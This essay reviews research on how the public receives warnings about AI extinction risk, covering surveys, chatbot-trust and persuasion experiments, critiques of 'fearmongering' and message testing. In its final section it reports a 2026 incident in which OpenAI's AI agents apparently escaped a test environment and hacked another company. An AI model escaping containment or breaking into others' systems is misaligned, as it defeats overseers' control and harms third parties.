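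The limited evidence on existential risk suggests that the general public is in something more like a bubble than an echo chamber. When the observatory asked Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, without mentioning AI, 7% named it in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. Otto reports the latest figure in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and admits that the method is rough. (The observatory described the first rise as growth of 178%, but going from 6.9% to 12.3% is growth of 78%.) At that time, a single article or video seemed to change many minds, which should be harder in an echo chamber. But people who had heard the warnings and rejected them would also leave AI off their lists, so a low figure does not prove that people hadn't heard the warnings.

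We can't learn much from these results about communities dedicated to building AI faster or to stopping it. The observatory recruited from a survey panel, and members of such communities probably know the other side's arguments and have a stock explanation for why people make them. For people who want AI built faster, that explanation can be a charge like Sacks's, that Anthropic's fears are a strategy for capturing regulators, or LeCun's remark about agendas.

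A community can agree about a danger without being an echo chamber. Many members of the Effective Altruism Forum share the observatory's worries, but when it published its results there, members questioned the sample, the measure and the story about Hawking. One thread is weak evidence, but it suggests checking whether people can criticize their own side's evidence without losing their standing.

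### Chatbots as sources

A chatbot can also act as an opinion leader, since it passes on what others have published to someone who has read less. It has no standing in a community to lose, and some people may think a machine has no agenda. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how much Germans trust a chatbot, using the Muenster inventory's ratings of expertise, integrity and benevolence.

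In the first experiment, in October 2023, 508 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on buying sunscreen with nanoparticles. They read a conversation in which an invented chatbot, ChatAI, gave accurate information about the sunscreen. Half of them also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. The disclaimer's effect size for trustworthiness was 0.07, compared with 0.55 for people's attitude toward chatbots and 0.28 for their attitude toward nanoparticles in sunscreen.

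This is weaker support than it looks for the view that people trust whatever confirms their feelings, because the researchers measured these "prior" attitudes after people had read the conversation and rated ChatAI. Anyone who had just called a chatbot trustworthy might well go on to express a good opinion of chatbots. The disclaimer also had little chance to work, because 55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered it, although excluding those participants did not change the result.

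The second experiment, with 1,059 people in February 2024, attributed the same information either to ChatAI or to a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants rated the scientist more trustworthy, at 5.64 on a seven-point scale against 5.11 for the chatbot. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would see the chatbot as more objective. Participants rated the scientist more objective too, and this accounted for most of his advantage in trustworthiness. But the two ratings were so closely correlated that participants may hardly have distinguished between them.

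Both experiments measured stated trust, not willingness to buy the sunscreen, and the chatbot's half-point disadvantage might make no difference to the latter. Other research suggests that AI-written text can influence people even when they have not asked for it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search results about disputed health issues. Some pages included an AI-generated summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none.

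People who saw a summary in their search results moved toward its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person to around the 60th percentile of those who saw no summary. Summaries about harms also reduced support for related policies by a similar amount, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on that support. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, warnings in search results could affect views on regulation more than reassurance does. Summaries about harms also changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle.

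Xu and colleagues did not show anyone the same paragraph as an ordinary search result or under a newspaper's name. Their experiment therefore shows that a short, prominent summary changes opinions, but not that people defer to AI.

### Where chatbots get their claims

Muck Rack, a public relations database, counted 15 million quotes in chatbots' answers and found that about a quarter came from journalism, according to The Decoder's *One in four quotes in AI chatbot responses comes from journalism*. Reuters was the most common source. If journalists are biased in whom they quote about AI, chatbots could pass that bias on to people who never read a newspaper.

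The other sources can be worse. In 2026 a government-funded service at the University of Iceland prepared to answer questions about the country's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. Experts reviewed its answers before the launch (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*). When the AI searched the open web, 35% of the reviewed answers cited at least one source that an expert flagged, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Well-written answers were no more likely to have sound sources. In 287 web-search answers, the system never cited Iceland's public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source. In Nguyen's terms this is a bubble, because a voter relying on the service would miss an important source without knowing it.

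Instructing the AI to prefer a list of reliable websites raised those sites' share of its citations only from 12% to 21%. When the researchers restricted the AI to articles that experts had written and approved, experts flagged far fewer sources, and only for being out of date, but the AI often declined to answer. A service about AI policy would face a harder choice between using only approved articles and answering more questions, because expert articles on AI become outdated within months and the questions keep changing.

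### Calling a chatbot biased

If chatbots gain influence partly by seeming neutral, critics can weaken that influence by attacking their neutrality. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026 in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Each participant believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as intended. ChatGPT then tried to change their mind over three rounds of conversation.

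Before the conversation, one group of participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources favoring the opposing party. A second group saw a stronger version, which added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a leader of that party (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). A third group read only about a general bias that AI companies try to correct, and a fourth read nothing.

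Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who got no warning and by 0.86 points among those who got the stronger warning, which therefore reduced persuasion by 28%. The milder partisan warning reduced it by 23%. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who got the stronger one.

The real reduction may be somewhat larger. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people because they had just expressed a misconception, and some of them would have answered more moderately the second time without any conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the conversation itself would have moved people by 1.0 point without the warning and 0.66 with it, a 34% reduction.

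The partisan warnings worked much better than the German disclaimer, though the two were judged on different outcomes. The disclaimer raised doubts about ChatAI's competence, while the partisan warnings told people that ChatGPT favored the other party. Warnings about party bias reduced persuasion significantly more than the warning about general bias, which suggests that participants cared less about whether ChatGPT made errors than about which party the errors favored.

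People who read the stronger warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more, as we might expect members of an echo chamber to do with an outsider. But ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect on them, so one warning did not create anything as strong as an echo chamber. Months of similar warnings from a trusted creator might do more. Republicans who read no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, after politicians and commentators had spent much of 2025 calling it "woke".

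The chatbot experiments concerned sunscreen, health and economics, and the Icelandic service answered questions about Europe. None of them was about AI policy, so applying them to AI regulation means reasoning by analogy. The analogy is weakest on the chatbot maker's motives. OpenAI has no obvious interest in whether people wear sunscreen, but it has a large one in whether governments restrict AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether AI companies should have to pass independent safety tests is consulting a product of one of those companies. She might therefore discount a reassuring answer and give more weight to a worrying one, which would seem to go against the company's interest. Or she might not think about who made the chatbot, just as more than half of the Germans failed to recall the disclaimer.

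## When a warning about AI sounds credible, and when it sounds like fearmongering

When a reporter, a creator or a chatbot passes on a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, some of the people who hear it call it fearmongering. They mean that the speaker exaggerates the danger, knowingly or carelessly, for effect or gain. A listener can't easily check this charge, because she would need to know both how great the danger is and what motivates the speaker. Bad motives and exaggeration also don't always occur together. An executive who warns of a danger only to impress investors might still be right about it, and a worried scientist might sincerely overstate one.

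Some critics of AI warnings argue about the speaker instead of the danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalog of the reasoning people use in arguments about AI risk, includes the claims that fiction has taught the public to fear AI and that men who talk about extinction are really anxious about losing status to cleverer machines. Neither claim implies that anyone is lying, and either might explain why some people believe in the danger, but a man who is anxious about his status can still be right about AI.

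### What the critics object to

Critics' strongest objections, which don't depend on anyone's psychology, are that talk of extinction is speculation about systems nobody has built, that it distracts from the harm AI does now, and that it flatters AI companies by making their products sound all-powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the second objection the Distraction Argument and lists it as one of the three most popular arguments against worrying about existential risk.

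*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 Nature editorial, argues that doomsday talk distracts from present risks in a way that serves technology companies. The image of an all-powerful machine, it argues, drives countries to race each other in AI, which brings the companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also says that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American the same year, listing "existential risk" itself as "fearmongering terminology".

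*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) compares fear of AI with a moral panic, in which public outrage at a supposed threat far exceeds the actual harm. In a classic moral panic, people try to suppress a group that violates traditional norms. The paper argues that fear of AI differs because the elites who sell the technology encourage the alarm.

Critics have also doubted that company heads believe their own warnings. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the executives thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments.

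An executive who warns about AI but keeps building it may still believe the warning if he thinks that rivals would carry on without him. People who believe that no company can slow down alone would be more likely to ask governments to step in. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies did something like this in July 2026, when they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. But an executive who only wanted to keep earning could also say that his rivals would carry on without him, so his staying in business is weak evidence either way.

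The critics also disagree about what the companies want. *Nature*'s editors thought warnings of doom help companies avoid regulation, while David Sacks thinks Anthropic's warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture. Someone who accepts both theories can treat any warning as self-serving, whether it leads to rules or prevents them, and so can't learn anything from the warning.

### Price's low bar

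The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered the *Nature* editorial with a principle from risk management. The worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before it can be safely ignored. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they treat many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to be having, because missing a real one does far more harm than a false alarm. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

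The principle can be expressed as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the chance of a disaster, $L$ the loss it would cause, $C$ the cost of a precaution and $r$ the share of the risk that the precaution would remove. The precaution is worth taking if

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

A safety rule that costs a thousandth as much as a disaster and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if the chance of disaster is above 1%. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put that chance at 5%. If the disaster were ten times worse, the threshold would fall to 0.1% for the same cost. A rule that removed none of the risk would not be worth having at any probability.

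Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger, even experts, carry the heavier burden of proof. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 5% could be wrong by a factor of five and still have been right to raise the alarm, but LeCun's position of "zero concerns" is justified only if the chance is negligible. Price adds that *Nature*'s editors can't have had the expertise to dismiss the danger so confidently when leading scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley are worried.

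Price compares the dispute with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation to delay, and managers overruled the engineers. The explosion killed all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the true rate was about one in 100. Price concludes that disliking a messenger because of the message is a danger sign. He concedes that the *Challenger* engineers knew the part that failed far better than anyone can know an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

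One objection is that the low bar rewards exaggeration. If tiny probabilities of vast harms deserve attention, anyone can demand attention by describing a vast enough harm, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but someone who exaggerates would also claim a sizable probability. The 2023 survey answers the objection better because it asked researchers in general for their estimates, not just those who had chosen to warn about AI.

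The charge of fearmongering and Price's argument can therefore both be correct. A speaker who puts the chance of human extinction at 50% when the evidence supports 2% is exaggerating, but a 2% chance would still justify a good deal of regulation.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics worry that people who hear about extinction will care less about immediate harms such as job loss and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, all Americans except for 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would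 differ in content but not tone.

The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading none. Asterisks mark effects that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A dash means the study did not use the measure in that form.

| What participants rated | Feb 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
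| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, but did not reliably make them worry less about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June's larger sample. In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

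This is good evidence that hearing about one danger doesn't lower concern about another, but the Distraction Argument is partly about attention. A legislature has time for only a few bills, even if survey participants rate every danger nine out of ten. The researchers also asked participants directly about immediate harms, which would have reminded anyone who had stopped thinking about them. Bender and Hanna's complaint was that companies misdirect regulators, which a survey of the public can't test.

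### Why people worry about extinction but don't act on it

The Seismic Foundation concluded that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. On October 20 and 21, 2025, it tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people act, for example by signing a petition. It tested three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (Trippenbach et al.).

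The test used best-worst scaling. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling, and they did this 15 times. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary scale they might rate everything highly. In its simplest form, a message's score is

$$\frac{b - w}{n}$$

where $b$ is the number of times people picked it as best, $w$ the number of times they picked it as worst and $n$ the number of times they saw it. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If 1,200 choices named it best and 700 named it worst, it would score about 0.14.

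Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores would average about zero whether all 18 messages moved people to act or none did. The test therefore shows that warnings about extinction are less compelling than warnings about jobs, but extinction warnings may still work. The messages also named no speaker, so the test can't show whether Hinton's name would have helped. The Seismic Foundation believes campaigners should start with everyday harms, and the result suits that strategy.

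Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with things they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly on AI.

Eleven months later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Timing may explain part of the difference from the Seismic result, since the poll followed a summer of alarming news about AI. The question was also easy to say yes to, because it asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. In a survey reported in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned that a technology "will" end the human race, while 84% were concerned about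 misinformation and 79% about children's development.

The results are also compatible because people can worry about AI without making it a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both. That is about one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the one in 18 among everyone else.

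Someone can sincerely believe that AI may end the world and still vote based on grocery prices. She may think that the danger is too far off or that she can't change it, or she may rarely think about it except when a pollster asks. The Seismic test measured what would move people to act, so extinction unsurprisingly did badly there, even if most people find it worrying.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. This may be why Seismic's respondents preferred messages about weapons of mass destruction to messages about extinction. People can easily imagine a terrorist with an AI-designed weapon without believing that software can have aims.

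### A concrete case

Telling the story of a single victim raises concern about AI, but not by much. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers wrote short stories about risks such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and biased facial recognition. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern before and after reading one story.

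All the stories raised concern. Those about a single victim raised it more than those that used statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid, but the difference was 0.06, which is tiny on any ordinary rating scale. So the choice between a victim and a statistic mattered much less than the advice often given to campaigners suggests.

A warning about extinction has no real victims to describe yet, but it can evidently still be vivid. The most compelling story Ward's team tested was about an invented person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, while the other stories came from news reports. The team measured readers' concern, not their trust in the writer, so it is an inference that vividness also makes a warning more credible. It could make a warning less credible to people who notice that somebody has chosen a touching story to alarm them.

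### A remedy that might work

A frightening message can make people more afraid of a danger while making the message less believable. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, found signs of this in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, which she described on the Effective Altruism Forum. One group read an article that covered only the catastrophic risks of AI. A second read a hopeful version that stressed promising ways to reduce those risks, a third read a mixture of the two, and a fourth read nothing.

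The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. But readers found this article less credible than the others, which partly offset the effect of the fear. This is the closest thing to a measured penalty for sounding like a fearmonger about AI, though participants weren't asked whether they considered the article fearmongering.

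All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work and to find the article credible, and Johanna thinks this explains at least part of its advantage. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, so campaigners for a pause may need a different message from campaigners for a regulator.

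Johanna admits that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Otto, of the Existential Risk Observatory, pointed out in a comment that she used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the articles could have caused the differences. Johanna also did not randomly vary how effective people thought regulation would be, and people who already wanted a regulator may have been more optimistic about what it could do.

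The cost comparison above gives a reason to expect her result. If listeners think a rule wouldn't reduce the risk, convincing them that the risk is larger gives them no reason to support the rule. Psychologists have mostly studied fear appeals in health, where people can often act on the fear themselves, for example by quitting smoking. Voters can't make an AI system safe themselves, so their support depends even more on being convinced that somebody else can.

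Warnings can increase support for regulation without mentioning extinction or offering a remedy. In a May 2024 survey experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some read a mock news article on the risks of AI for jobs, education, health care and public safety, others read a matching article on its benefits, and the rest read only a definition of AI. The warning raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, while the article about benefits did not lower it. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not apply this check to the group that had no article, so the remaining article readers may have been more attentive than that group.

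Readers of the warning also became 0.22 points more inclined to think that science replaces old problems with new ones. The article named no scientist, so it is unclear whether a scientist who warns about AI would personally lose trust.

### A speaker with nothing to gain

Liberals in focus groups found warnings from the heads of AI companies fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women used dials to register their reactions as they listened to scripts about AI. In late July 2026, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned of them.

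We might expect people to believe company heads who warn against their own interest, but the conservatives may have thought the men risked nothing by giving these warnings, or may have disliked them for other reasons. The script named three famous people together and no unknown executive or independent scientist, so we can't tell from the groups whether people were reacting to company heads in general or to Altman in particular.

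Polling in September suggests that distrust of AI leaders does not stop people from believing them. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that most Americans in a Politico poll accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. In the Quinnipiac poll that month, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. They may have believed the leaders despite distrusting them, or reached the same conclusion from other sources.

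People may find a warning about AI catastrophe more believable when the speaker has nothing to gain from it, but this is still inferred from research on other subjects, such as the criminal who asked for stricter courts. The experiments that randomly varied who made a claim about AI concerned its energy use, and it hardly mattered whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist.

Recent resignations show that personal sacrifice alone does not guarantee a warning wide attention. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and about one million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. All three gave up jobs at leading companies and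 made broadly similar complaints.

Several of Coxon's former colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their support is stronger evidence than ordinary agreement, because they were in a good position to know if he was wrong about the company and their employer might not have liked what they said. Their views on extinction are weaker evidence, since people who work together on AI safety have probably read the same arguments.

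Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the public's shock at learning that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Estimates such as 10% and 20% had been in the news for years. People may have found them more believable when they felt they were overhearing experts than when a campaigner addressed the public, but no experiment has tested this.

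### Stated uncertainty and false alarms

Critics can also point to earlier predictions of catastrophe that never came true. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several, including the population bomb and peak oil. It attributes existential warnings about AI to the same appetite for doom and flatly states that they are wrong.

The list is a fair reason for suspicion, but some disasters don't happen because people heed the warning, so an unfulfilled warning isn't necessarily a false one. A record of past predictions is also a poor test of extinction warnings, as it was for Hinton and LeCun, because it would look the same whether or not the danger from AI is real.

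How much a quiet period should damage a forecaster depends on how sure he was. Suppose one person says that there is a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and another says 10%. A skeptic puts it at 1%. A listener initially thinks each forecaster is as likely to be right as the skeptic. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, her confidence in the first forecaster, compared with the skeptic, should fall from 50% to

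$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.99} \approx 9\%$$

Her confidence in the second should fall only to

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.99} \approx 48\%$$

A speaker who admits uncertainty loses much less credibility from a false alarm. But he is harder to prove wrong, so a clever fearmonger would also give a probability such as 10%. Stating uncertainty shows that a speaker is careful about his claims, but not that his number is right.

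No one has tested whether admitting uncertainty makes a warning about AI more believable when people hear it. Hinton's phrase "wild guess" might strike some listeners as honest and others as proof that he knows nothing. In the closest experiment, the German one on ChatAI, a disclaimer made no significant difference to trust, but that disclaimer was about the quality of the chatbot's sources, not the size of a danger.

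If Slovic's asymmetry principle applies to people who give warnings as well as to people who run power stations, a scientist could lose more trust from one exposed exaggeration than they gain from several accurate warnings. This is also an inference, but it suggests that people who warn about AI should correct inflated claims on their own side, even when those claims help them.

### An event that bears the warning out

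Between the July and August rounds of Engagious focus groups, news broke that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the script's references to Musk, Altman and Amodei with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings about the future had seemed like conjecture in July, and that the real case made them plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

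The groups are a weak test of this explanation. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and no comparison group heard the old script in August. The new script also included an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Either change might have helped. The new participants may also have been more worried to start with, even if they had not heard of the hack.

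Still, the size of the reported change makes it likely that the incident caused part of it. The incident also let participants judge the danger without trusting the three executives. In response, they mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that Hollywood makes an AI takeover seem unreal, but that effect may last only until people hear about a real case that resembles the film.

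The incident made less difference to participants' views on policy. In July they already supported six specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives accepted these measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that government would enforce them competently. So campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to win support for such rules, although fear might still affect how much people care whether they pass.

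Events can also make people more receptive to a warning without being evidence for it. Lichtenberg points out that public opinion on local data centers shifted from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, so Coxon's post reached people who were already angry with the industry. Higher electricity bills aren't evidence that AI could cause human extinction, but people who resent AI companies may be more willing to believe the worst about them, as the fourth view predicts.

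He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim becomes more plausible to people just because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so someone who saw Coxon's post after 100 million others could not tell from the view count whether the warning was true. She did learn that it was popular and that people in a position to know had not contradicted it.
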